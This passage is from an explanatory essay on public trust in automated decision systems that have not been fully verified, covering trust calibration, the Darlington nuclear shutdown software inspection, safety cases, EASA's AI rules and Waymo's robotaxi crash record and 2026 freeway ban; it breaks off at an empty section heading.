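# Public trust in automated decision systems that have not been fully verified

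## What trust, confidence and verification mean for automated decisions

An automated decision system is a machine that makes decisions about people or events, or recommends them to a person who then decides. Hospitals use such systems to read scans, carmakers to steer cars, welfare agencies to sort claims, and sports bodies to call a ball in or out. The public often encounters these systems before anyone has shown how they behave in all the conditions they will face. Whether people accept them at that stage depends partly on the machines and partly on trust.

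Suppose a woman photographs a rash on her forearm, and a phone app returns "probably eczema, no need to see a doctor". Before accepting that, she would need to know how often the app is wrong and in which direction, since a missed infection could do her much more harm than a needless appointment. She would also want to know whether the testers tried it on skin like hers, in photographs as badly lit as hers, and who is responsible if it fails. *Trustworthy Evidence for Trustworthy Technology*, a paper by Matthews, Hedin and Canellas for the engineers' professional body IEEE, raises similar questions about software that advises on claims for public benefits. It names four conditions for informed trust: effectiveness (sound evidence that the system is fit for its purpose), competence (its operators have the skills it requires), accountability (clear lines of responsibility for outcomes) and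 transparency (access to relevant information about its design and testing).

The woman with the rash can check almost none of this. Matthews and colleagues therefore think the people who make and run a system should have to produce the evidence, a burden that now falls on its users and the people it decides about. Even then, she would have to judge evidence that other people produced.

### Trust and reliance

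Trust is the willingness to be exposed to harm from a system or institution because one expects it to perform well. Reliance is acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. *Trust in automation* (2004), by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, is the standard treatment of this difference for machines. It describes a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See treat trust as the attitude and reliance as the behaviour. The definition of trust as a willingness, which they trace to a 1995 paper by Roger Mayer and colleagues, places trust slightly later in the sequence but still treats it as a state of mind rather than an action.

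People can easily trust a system without using it. The woman may think the app excellent and still not use it, because her sister is a nurse and lives next door. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues point out in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025) that people who trust a system may still do the job themselves when an error would be serious.

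People also commonly rely on systems they don't trust. A woman who can't see a dermatologist for four months might buy the cream an app suggested, even though she doubts the advice. Anyone who measured trust by counting downloads or purchases would wrongly record her as satisfied and trusting.

In 1994 Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. The information helped users judge how reliable the program was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, according to *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023). Mehrotra and colleagues also find that researchers still confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance, and that the field has no single definition of appropriate trust. So the meaning of a reported rise in "trust" depends on whether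 the study measured questionnaire answers or what people did, such as pressing a button.

Some philosophers would object to speaking of trust in an app. Most of them define trust as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, but they disagree about what that factor is. Annette Baier thought it was the possibility of betrayal. When an alarm clock breaks, its owner may be disappointed but is not betrayed. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, held that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, including firms and government bodies. C. Thi Nguyen disagrees in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, which argues that people can trust objects by no longer questioning their reliability, as a climber does with her rope.

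Nguyen's usage is closer to how people talk, and the definition above allows for it. But Baier's point still applies to blame. If the app misses an infection, the woman may be disappointed in the software, but she can feel betrayed by the company that sold it or the clinic that recommended it.

### Trustworthiness and calibrated trust

Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust, regardless of how much people trust it. A user might dismiss the app as a gimmick even though it catches nearly every dangerous rash. Or she might trust it completely because it looks professional, even though its makers never tested it on skin as dark as hers.

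In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture on trust and audit, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that public debate dwells on trust and neglects trustworthiness. She argues that trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if it is well placed. Her examples include investors who wrongly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings, and parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease. She denies that opinion polls can show who deserves trust, since they record attitudes and large numbers of people can be wrong. In *Trustworthy Algorithms* (2018), the statistician David Spiegelhalter applied this argument to software. He argued that organisations should aim to demonstrate trustworthiness rather than increase trust, both in what a system outputs ("probably eczema") and in what they claim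 about it ("right nine times in ten").

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Overtrust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Two tendencies lead people away from calibrated trust. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person.

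Trust can be calibrated without being high. If the app gets six rashes in ten right, and the woman treats its answer as a weak hint and calls her doctor, her trust is calibrated even though the app is not very trustworthy and she is not relying on it. Trust can also be calibrated without good reasons. She might trust an excellent app because she likes its logo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy. Her trust in the excellent app is well-grounded only by luck, and judging apps by their logos will mislead her when a worse app has a logo she prefers.

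A generally trusting person can still be well calibrated. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of the machine's failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This is a single result, which Lee and See call unexpected.

They add two refinements that matter for the app, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Someone who has the same moderate trust in every health app, good or bad, has low resolution. Specificity is whether trust matches how well a particular part of a system works at a given moment. An app may be good on fungal infections but poor on moles, or good in daylight but poor in a dim bathroom, so a single level of trust will be wrong for some cases.

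Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation: performance (what the machine does, including its record), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Someone deciding whether to trust an app that identifies rashes may have evidence of its performance from friends who say it got theirs right. She is unlikely to understand its process, and its purpose might worry her if the maker also sells eczema cream. Trust that rests on only one basis tends to be fragile, and most members of the public rely only on performance, which they usually hear about from others.

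### Two meanings of confidence

Public confidence is the general expectation that a system and the people who run it will perform properly. Statistical confidence is a largely unrelated concept, the long-run rate at which a statistical method gives a correct bound.

Suppose a tester picks 300 photographs of dangerous rashes at random from the kind the app will receive, and the app flags every one. The app could still miss some dangerous rashes in use. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in 300 tries would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The tester can therefore report, at 95% confidence, that the app misses fewer than about 1 dangerous rash in 100. This means that over many such tests, bounds calculated this way would be correct at least 95% of the time, not that this particular bound has a 95% chance of being correct. Statistical confidence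 is also separate from public confidence, which may be high when nobody has run a test or low after thousands of successful ones.

The calculation also depends on the test cases being drawn "at random from the kind the app will meet". *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) illustrates this condition with a home pregnancy test. The test's error rates in one group of women are a guide to its future errors only if later users resemble that group. If it is tested on teenagers and sold to middle-aged women, the old figures may no longer hold. The bound could then be wrong for the people using the product, even if the arithmetic is correct.

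### Verification and what "comprehensive" adds

Verification is producing evidence, by proof, testing or inspection, that a system does what is claimed for it. Engineers often use the word more narrowly and pair it with validation. In IEEE's *System Verification And Validation*, verification means checking whether the builders built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether they built the right system for the people who need it. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction and adds that validation requires knowledge of the system's use and its context. It treats testing as one method of evaluation among many.

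The rash app could meet its specification and still work poorly for people at home. Suppose the specification requires it to flag 95% of melanomas in photographs from a clinic's camera, and it does. It may still do badly with photographs from a phone held at arm's length over a shoulder. The evidence would support the maker's claim if it covered only the clinic result, but verifying a claim that the app is safe for people at home would include what engineers call validation.

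Other people can vouch for the evidence through certification, audits and safety cases. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a system meets a set standard, and its value depends on that standard and the checking behind it. An audit is an examination of a system or its maker against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. O'Neill describes audit as second-order information about how well someone performs a first-order task. An audit can give the people under examination a reason to behave well and give everyone else grounds for placing or refusing trust. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

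An audit may show that a system is trustworthy without helping people judge that for themselves. O'Neill gives the example of a medical consent form. The doctor is probably trustworthy, but the form is so complex that the patient who signs it learns nothing she could use to judge the doctor. A 400-page test report on the rash app would leave her in much the same position.

Verification is comprehensive when it covers the full range of conditions in which the system will be used. For the app, these include the skin tones, ages, cameras, lighting and diseases found in actual use, including rare, dangerous diseases. They also include the people using it, since a nurse and a frightened parent will do different things with the same answer. NIST notes that evaluation results are time-bound, because the surroundings of a system change and some systems change themselves.

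There is no agreed point at which verification becomes comprehensive. The current IEEE standard for verification and validation (IEEE, 2024) sets different requirements for different "integrity levels", so the work required varies between systems. NIST's 2025 outline offers a framework for choosing methods but does not prescribe them, because NIST considers the field to be moving too fast. In August 2026, NIST released a further draft to help organisations build their own assessments instead of using one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). In that draft, NIST was still inviting comment on what testing, evaluation, validation and verification mean.

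Whether a system is fully verified therefore depends on its claimed use. A maker could claim that its software helps a dermatologist sort photographs from one clinic, or that the same software tells anyone with a phone whether to see a doctor. Evidence that is comprehensive for the first claim would be inadequate for the second. The maker can make verification easier by claiming less, provided that people use the system only as claimed.

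### Whose trust is at stake

Most of the research that Lee and See review concerns operators, the people who run a system or work with its output. Pilots and plant controllers are operators, and so is a nurse who uses the rash app to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Operators can usually switch the system on or off, see many of its decisions and learn from its mistakes.

People subject to a system's decisions are often in a weaker position than its operators. The woman at home is both, and can delete the app. A benefits claimant may not know that software scored her claim, and cannot opt out if she does, so she has little choice about relying on it. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that such decisions are legitimate only if people have a rational basis for developing trust and a meaningful ability to exercise distrust, by questioning a decision and having someone examine it. The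 usual way to provide that ability is human review, meaning any arrangement in which a person can check, change or reject a machine's decision.

Bystanders bear risk without using the system or being the subject of its decision. A pedestrian near a driverless car is the familiar example, but the rash app also has bystanders, such as the classmates of a child whose infection it misclassified as eczema. Nobody asked for bystanders' consent, so their trust appears mainly as public confidence, or as political pressure when that confidence is lost.

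Regulators decide whether to approve a system for use, often on evidence that its maker produced. Their decision then becomes evidence for others. Schlicker and colleagues describe how judgements of trustworthiness pass from designers to certifiers to users, with each group leaving cues for the next. A patient who sees an approval mark is trusting the regulator's reading of the maker's tests, and she has no easy way to find out if that reading was too generous.

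There are four competing views on what should earn the public's acceptance of an automated decision system. The first is that makers should verify a system thoroughly before the public relies on it, because the people exposed to its errors cannot check it themselves. The second is that a good record in use can earn acceptance, as it has for many things that few of their users understand. The third is that trust should rest on accountable people and institutions, who can explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. The fourth is that people already rely on unverified machines too readily, so their acceptance is poor evidence that a system deserves it.

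## The case for verifying systems before the public relies on them

The argument for verifying systems first starts from the fact that the public cannot check most of them itself, so somebody else has to. In *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*, Kurt Asmis describes a regulator as an extra level of protection that the public has decided it needs. Asmis headed the division of Canada's nuclear regulator that decided whether to accept safety-critical software, and he saw the regulator's work as asking for evidence.

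People who want systems verified first tend to define "dependable" strictly. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009), Jackson argues that a system is not dependable without evidence that it is, even if it happens to have no faults, because trusting it would not be rational. Similarly, Jackson remarks that a program from an unknown website isn't safe just because it turns out to contain no virus.

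Some early failures do harm that no later fix can undo, so makers can't always release a system and fix failures as they appear, though that is probably fine for a photo editor. In Panama in 2001, badly engineered software in a radiation-therapy machine led to fatal overdoses, some 15 years after similar accidents with a machine called the Therac. The US Food and Drug Administration had certified the Panama machine. Jackson concludes that certifiers should ask for direct evidence about the product, not just evidence that its maker followed an approved process.

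Waiting for a track record is an especially poor option for safety equipment. A reactor's shutdown system does little except collect and display data in normal operation, so years of normal operation are weak evidence of what it would do in an accident.

Proponents also argue that checking finished software costs much more than building software that someone can check. Their main example is a Canadian power station.

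### The Darlington shutdown systems

Darlington, a nuclear station east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent shutdown systems. One system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. The station's owner, Ontario Hydro, and the reactors' developer, AECL, used software alone to determine when to shut down a reactor. The shutdown systems were the first software-based safety systems in a Canadian nuclear plant, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum record in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry* (2011).

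*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives the fullest account, based on interviews with the utility, the regulator and the consultants on both sides. It reports that Ontario Hydro expected the switch to computers to save about C$1 million. In June 1982 the regulator, then the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle but asked the utility to keep the system as simple as past designs. Its auditors grew uneasy as the work went on, and in 1985 they found that the developers were not always following their own plan and had started coding before they issued a specification. By March 1987 the Board's staff could not tell from the documents whether the software did what it was supposed to.

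The Board also had no settled way to judge such software. According to Asmis, it did not know how software fails, how often it fails, or how to measure its reliability. The Board's experience with physical equipment was only a partial guide. Engineers who test a containment building at 1.15 times its design pressure can expect it to hold at lower pressures too, but a program can handle two nearly identical inputs correctly and still fail on one that lies between them. Spare copies of a program also do not protect against a mistake in it, because every copy contains the same mistake.

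In mid-1987 the Board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist at Queen's University. He judged the software inadequate for safety-critical use and recommended restructuring it. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused, arguing that the code had a good history, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. Their position had some merit. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher hired by the utility, thought the code was reviewable, although she too recommended changes. By January 1989 the plant was almost ready to run and the two sides were deadlocked, so Parnas proposed a mathematical inspection of the existing code to break the deadlock.

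### How the inspection worked

The inspection began with a precise statement of what the software should do. The existing requirements were in English and pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), and people had complained that they were ambiguous. A team at AECL rewrote them as tables that listed conditions and the required output for each.

Wassyng and Lawford's *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* (2003) sets out two rules for a proper table. No two conditions can hold at once, which prevents contradictory instructions. At least one condition must always hold, which prevents cases the table doesn't cover.

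Suppose a reactor must shut down when coolant pressure falls below 90 units. Pressure readings fluctuate, so to keep the shutdown signal from switching on and off around that value, the designers decide that once the signal is on, it should turn off only when pressure rises above 95. The middle column below gives their requirement.

| Coolant pressure | Required signal | Signal from the code |
|---|---|---|
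| Below 90 | Shut down | Shut down |
| 90 to 95 | Same as before | Keep running |
| Above 95 | Keep running | Keep running |

The conditions satisfy both rules. If the last row began at 96 instead, a reader could see that a pressure of 95.5 had no instruction.

The right-hand column comes from the next step, in which a separate team, led from Ontario Hydro, worked through the program and wrote a table for each routine. These tables left out intermediate variables and gave outputs only in terms of inputs and their earlier values. In the example, a programmer wrote "if pressure is below 90, shut down; otherwise keep running" and forgot the middle band.

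Another team, independent of the one that had derived tables from the code, then compared the two sets. In this example, they would find a mismatch in the second row. If pressure drops to 85 and recovers to 92, the code cancels a shutdown that should continue. A tester who tried pressures of 80 and 100, or 92 on a reactor that had been running normally, would see the right answer each time. The error appears only if pressure has recently been below 90, and an ordinary list of test values could easily leave out that case.

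Ontario Hydro's safety division had to decide whether each mismatch mattered, and engineers changed the code only where safety was at stake. Finally, the utility and AECL presented the results to the regulator in a walkthrough moderated by an independent consultant. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the Board, ended up writing many of the proofs himself and asking questions when his results differed from the utility's.

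The teams did almost all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to produce the tables. Craigen and colleagues estimated the effort at 35 person-years. The paperwork for each shutdown system filled 25 three-inch binders, although the first system had only about 2,500 executable lines of code. *Parnas Tables*, a set of slides by Kelly, a retired participant, describes a routine with 34 executable lines that needed about 21 pages of tables. Parnas had advised that inspectors need quiet time to think, breaks, and evenings and weekends off, but Kelly remembers working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year.

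### What the regulator decided, and what it cost

The Board allowed low-power operation in November 1989, after the inspection of the first system, and full power in February 1990, after the second. In its letter, the Board called the software "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it once there was an appropriate standard. Until then, the licence allowed no changes to the shutdown systems. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the regulator could not have judged the safety of a change without repeating the whole inspection.

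Craigen and colleagues report that the shutdown computers cost about C$16 million including hardware, a quarter of which went to verification. They estimate that problems with the shutdown system delayed the licence by at least two to three months, and perhaps as long as a year, with each month costing C$20 million in interest. Even the low estimate comes to C$40–60 million, for a change that was supposed to save one million. But Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings also delayed Darlington.

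Kelly estimates that the verification cost much more, over $18 million. He seems to have assumed that 60 people worked 60 hours a week for a year, well above the peak of 25 to 30 people that Craigen and colleagues report. On either estimate, the delay probably cost more than the verification.

It is harder to say whether the plant became safer. Parnas said the review found a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Craigen and colleagues conclude that engineers changed the code in a few places where safety was an issue. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem. Kelly thinks the utility spent more than $30 million for no gain in safety, and complains that the inspection ignored timing problems and the compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions).

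According to Asmis, the regulator tested tools such as the compiler but did not inspect them in detail, because it thought they had already proved reliable in service. That was sensible, but it means that even this inspection relied partly on the tools' good record in use.

Darlington is only moderate evidence that verification makes a system safer, but it is better evidence that verification can make a system acceptable to a regulator who has reason to doubt the system. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements, thought the proofs added little except to convince the Board that the code matched the requirements, but that matters a lot to someone who has to answer to the public. Asmis recalls that the public was watching Darlington's software closely, and that everyone involved needed evidence that would stand up to scrutiny. He also lists loss of public confidence among the harms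 that regulators weigh when deciding how closely to look at something.

The 1990s redesign is the main evidence for building with verification in mind. The engineers wrote the requirements mathematically from the start. They put each feature that was likely to change in its own module, so that changing it would affect as little else as possible. They then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design, which split one very large job into two smaller ones. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) report in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that an automated theorem prover verified about 70% of the more than 200 blocks in the new design, and that staff dealt with the rest by hand. They could rerun the proofs overnight after any change. The regulator no longer reviewed everything, but chose a sample of the work after the developers had finished, so that they could not prepare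 for the review.

Critics often cite the cost of the first inspection as a reason to avoid the method. Lawford and Wassyng reply that any formal method would have struggled with software whose developers never planned for it. This seems right, but both men worked on the redesign, and they don't give its cost to compare with that of the first inspection. The claim that early verification is cheaper therefore rests on the judgment of experienced engineers.

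### Safety cases

Darlington's regulator had to work out what evidence it wanted while an almost finished plant waited for approval. A safety case requires the developer to work this out from the beginning. Wassyng and colleagues think the procedures developed from Darlington already had the substance of a safety case, if not the form. They describe its main parts as testable claims, evidence about the product, and an argument that connects the two. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) adds that a claim should state how dependable the system is supposed to be and what assumptions are made about the system's surroundings.

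For the phone app that judges rashes, a claim might be that it tells no more than one in a thousand people with a dangerous infection to stay at home. The evidence might include trials on photographs that patients took themselves. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that those patients resemble future users and that people will follow the app's advice to see a doctor. Any assumption that users photograph the rash in daylight has to be stated, and somebody has to be responsible for making sure they do.

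The wording of the claim matters a great deal. Jackson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its designers wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software blocked it until sensors detected that the wheels were turning. The aircraft aquaplaned on the wet runway, so the wheels did not turn. The software met its requirement, but the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. If the designers had stated the claim in terms of whether the aircraft was on the ground, they would have had to argue that an aircraft on the ground always has turning wheels, and a reviewer might well have noticed that this is false.

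Jackson wants a case to be complete, with no gaps for the certifier to fill, and sound, with no conclusion stronger than its evidence. He also wants a third party to be able to audit it without expert knowledge of the system. The National Research Council suggests, as a rule of thumb, that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. The public still has to trust a reviewer, but a proper review is affordable at that cost.

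The method's supporters admit that it has a serious weakness. Wassyng and colleagues note that there is little or no theory of how to trade off one kind of evidence against another, or how to find gaps in an argument. Two competent reviewers could therefore disagree about the same case and have no accepted way to settle the disagreement.

### Machine learning and aviation's rules

Aviation regulators have long required something close to the Darlington standard. Developers must connect each behaviour of the software to a written requirement and show by testing that they have met it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains why machine learning is hard to certify this way. Engineers train a model on data instead of writing out its rules, so regulators also have to assess the data and the validation methods. A trained model also has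 no readable rule for each case that an inspector could copy into a table, although mathematicians can prove some limited properties of trained networks.

Aviation regulators have responded by adapting their demand for evidence rather than dropping it. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. The EU's AI Act leaves civil aviation largely to the sector's own legislation (Mondaq, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so aviation authorities set the detailed requirements.

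EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 AI assists a person. Level 2 AI works with people and can make decisions automatically under their oversight. Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The 2025 proposal covers only the first two levels, and Unmanned Airspace reports that it leaves reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI for later. In June 2026 EASA released a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3 and reinforcement learning. None of this was binding law by September 2026. Public comments on the proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal was still needed to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

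EASA's AI roadmap lists establishing public confidence in AI-enabled aviation products as an unsolved problem, and the agency planned a public survey for 2026 on five uses of AI, including automatic drone landings and aircraft that taxi themselves. But Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that a system the public accepted would still have to pass every technical test and certification procedure. This is a clear example of the verification-first view that public acceptance may be necessary but cannot replace evidence.

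EASA's rules would keep an unproven system out of service, but some AI researchers want a similar condition to be met before companies can even build superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They do not specify what evidence should produce that consensus, a question that took years to settle at Darlington for a few thousand lines of code.

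### The objection from delay

Verifying a system before it is used delays its benefits. At Darlington, the cost of the delay was mostly interest, but delaying a system that detects cancer could lead to deaths.

Proponents reply that the standard should depend on the risk. Jackson says that a dependable radiotherapy machine may sometimes be unavailable but must never overdose a patient, so the strongest evidence should be that it won't overdose anyone. Canada's regulator similarly did not require a formal inspection of the software that controls Darlington's reactors in normal operation, because the method was too intensive to use on that software and the shutdown systems served as a backstop.

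They can also argue that much of the delay at Darlington was avoidable. The teams were inventing the method as they used it, and completion was always "two weeks away". Ontario Hydro came to want an agreed standard for such software. Wassyng and colleagues think certification becomes predictable if the regulator and the developer agree on the process in advance. Parnas, Asmis and Madey, who developed the method, present it in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* as a way to allow software into many safety-critical uses, not to keep it out.

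These replies deal with waste, but some delay would remain even if everyone planned well. The National Research Council accepts this. It says that developers who cannot produce adequate evidence at a reasonable cost may have to build a simpler system or promise less, and that some systems may be impossible to build to an appropriate standard with existing technology.

Waiting for verification is easy to accept when the existing system works well enough to keep using. Darlington's regulator did not think it could assume this. Asmis writes that software had safety advantages the Board was unwilling to give up, and that the decline of the older analog technology was also dangerous. Anyone who wants verification first therefore has to count the harm people suffer while they wait. Where that harm is large, a very strict standard could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

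## The case for letting a good record in use earn acceptance

Few people who use a lift have seen its inspection certificate or could explain how its brakes work. They get in because lifts hardly ever fall, and passengers board aircraft for much the same reason. On this view, a system that performs well in use for long enough has earned acceptance, even if nobody has fully verified it.

Human drivers are a better example than lifts or aircraft, which inspectors and certifiers check before the public rides in them. A driving test usually takes less than an hour and leaves out most of what a driver will meet, such as ice, floods, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The state licenses new drivers anyway, watches their records, and takes licences away from the worst.

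Proponents add that some evidence can come only from use, because testers can stage only the situations they think of. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, had been aiming to drive on freeways since 2009. When it opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master", according to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Within six months its cars were driving into freeway construction zones. The company was also unprepared for some situations on city streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists flooded roads, stopped school buses, a power outage and the traffic around a fireworks display.

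### The cost of waiting

People who want to release a system early also argue that waiting leads to more deaths when the human alternative is worse. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, is the best-known early statement of this argument. It compares releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the many futures they modeled, in which the cars spread and improved at different speeds. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Waymo cites this study to explain why it does not wait until its technology is perfect.

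A small example shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose a region has 1,000 road deaths a year when people do all the driving. Automated cars do 2% of the driving in the year they go on sale, and their share rises by 2 percentage points each year after that. They are 10% safer than people in years 1 to 10 and 75% safer from year 11, whether or not the public is using them by then. The number of deaths avoided in a year is 1,000 multiplied by the cars' share of driving, multiplied by their safety advantage. In year 11, that comes to 165 if the cars went on sale in year 1, but 15 if they have just gone on sale.

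| Policy and what follows | Deaths avoided over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Release in year 1 | 2,435 |
| Release in year 11 | 825 |
| Release in year 1, but the cars are 10% *more* dangerous than people for ten years | 2,215 |
| Release in year 1, but a backlash removes the cars after year 10, and adoption restarts from zero in year 12 | 785 |

Early release avoids 1,610 more deaths than late release, but only 110 of those in the first ten years. The rest are avoided later, because early release puts more cars on the road by the time the cars are good. The argument for early release can therefore hold even if the early cars drive slightly worse than people, but it may fail if people stop accepting the cars after some of them crash.

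It also assumes that somebody knows how safe the cars are on the day of release, which a record in use can't show. Waymo accepts this, and says that it uses a safety case to decide whether a car is safe enough to release and the crash record to check that decision afterwards. So even the main example of a record in use began with an attempt at verification.

When Kalra and Groves wrote, driverless cars had almost no record in use. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The record since then supports the general argument for release. But it only weakly tests the case Kalra and Groves cared most about, a car only slightly better than a human driver, because Waymo's cars seem to be much better than that.

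### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company's own researchers calculate that the cars had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020. There were 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58. These figures include crashes that hurt anyone inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

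Waymo says its researchers calculated the crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the company operates. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo's cars used, and left out freeways. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver usually adds only one to Waymo's. They then weighted the human rate towards the districts where Waymo drives most, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Finally, they raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

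That last adjustment helps Waymo only a little. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The comparison for serious crashes doesn't use it.

Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, but an outside check is more reassuring because the company has an obvious interest in showing that its cars are safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS found in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

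IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. Both could be right, since the two studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the size of the advantage clearly depends on what one counts.

There are other reasons for caution. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it is not the same as beating a careful driver. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's comparison does not adjust for time of day, its main cities get little snow, and the company says it has not driven enough miles to test for a difference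 in deaths alone. Still, these problems would have to make the human rate more than five times too high to cancel out an 82% reduction. It seems very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the average driver does.

### Freeways and recalls

Waymo's comparison covers only city streets, so it provides no direct evidence about freeways, where the company had its worst trouble in 2026. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public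 safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, though it kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. It said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

Within days, Waymo issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company had already recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and nearly 3,900 in June 2026 for failing to recognise ramp closures and construction zones.

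Waymo's good record elsewhere and a specific warning about this fault were not enough to protect the people working on Route 101. Similar incidents in May had led Waymo to pause its freeway service and make corrections, and it gradually restored the service from late July. The DMV complained that the cars kept entering construction zones despite those corrections. A supporter of learning from use could still say that the method worked, because cars on the road revealed a fault that testing had missed and a regulator removed them before they hurt anyone.

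Crash rates also leave out near misses and obstruction. In June, a CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. A service that gives half a million rides a week could have hundreds of such incidents even if Waymo is right. A car that blocks an ambulance for two minutes may do serious harm, but if it hits nothing, that harm would not appear in a count of crashes.

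### Whether the record has won people over

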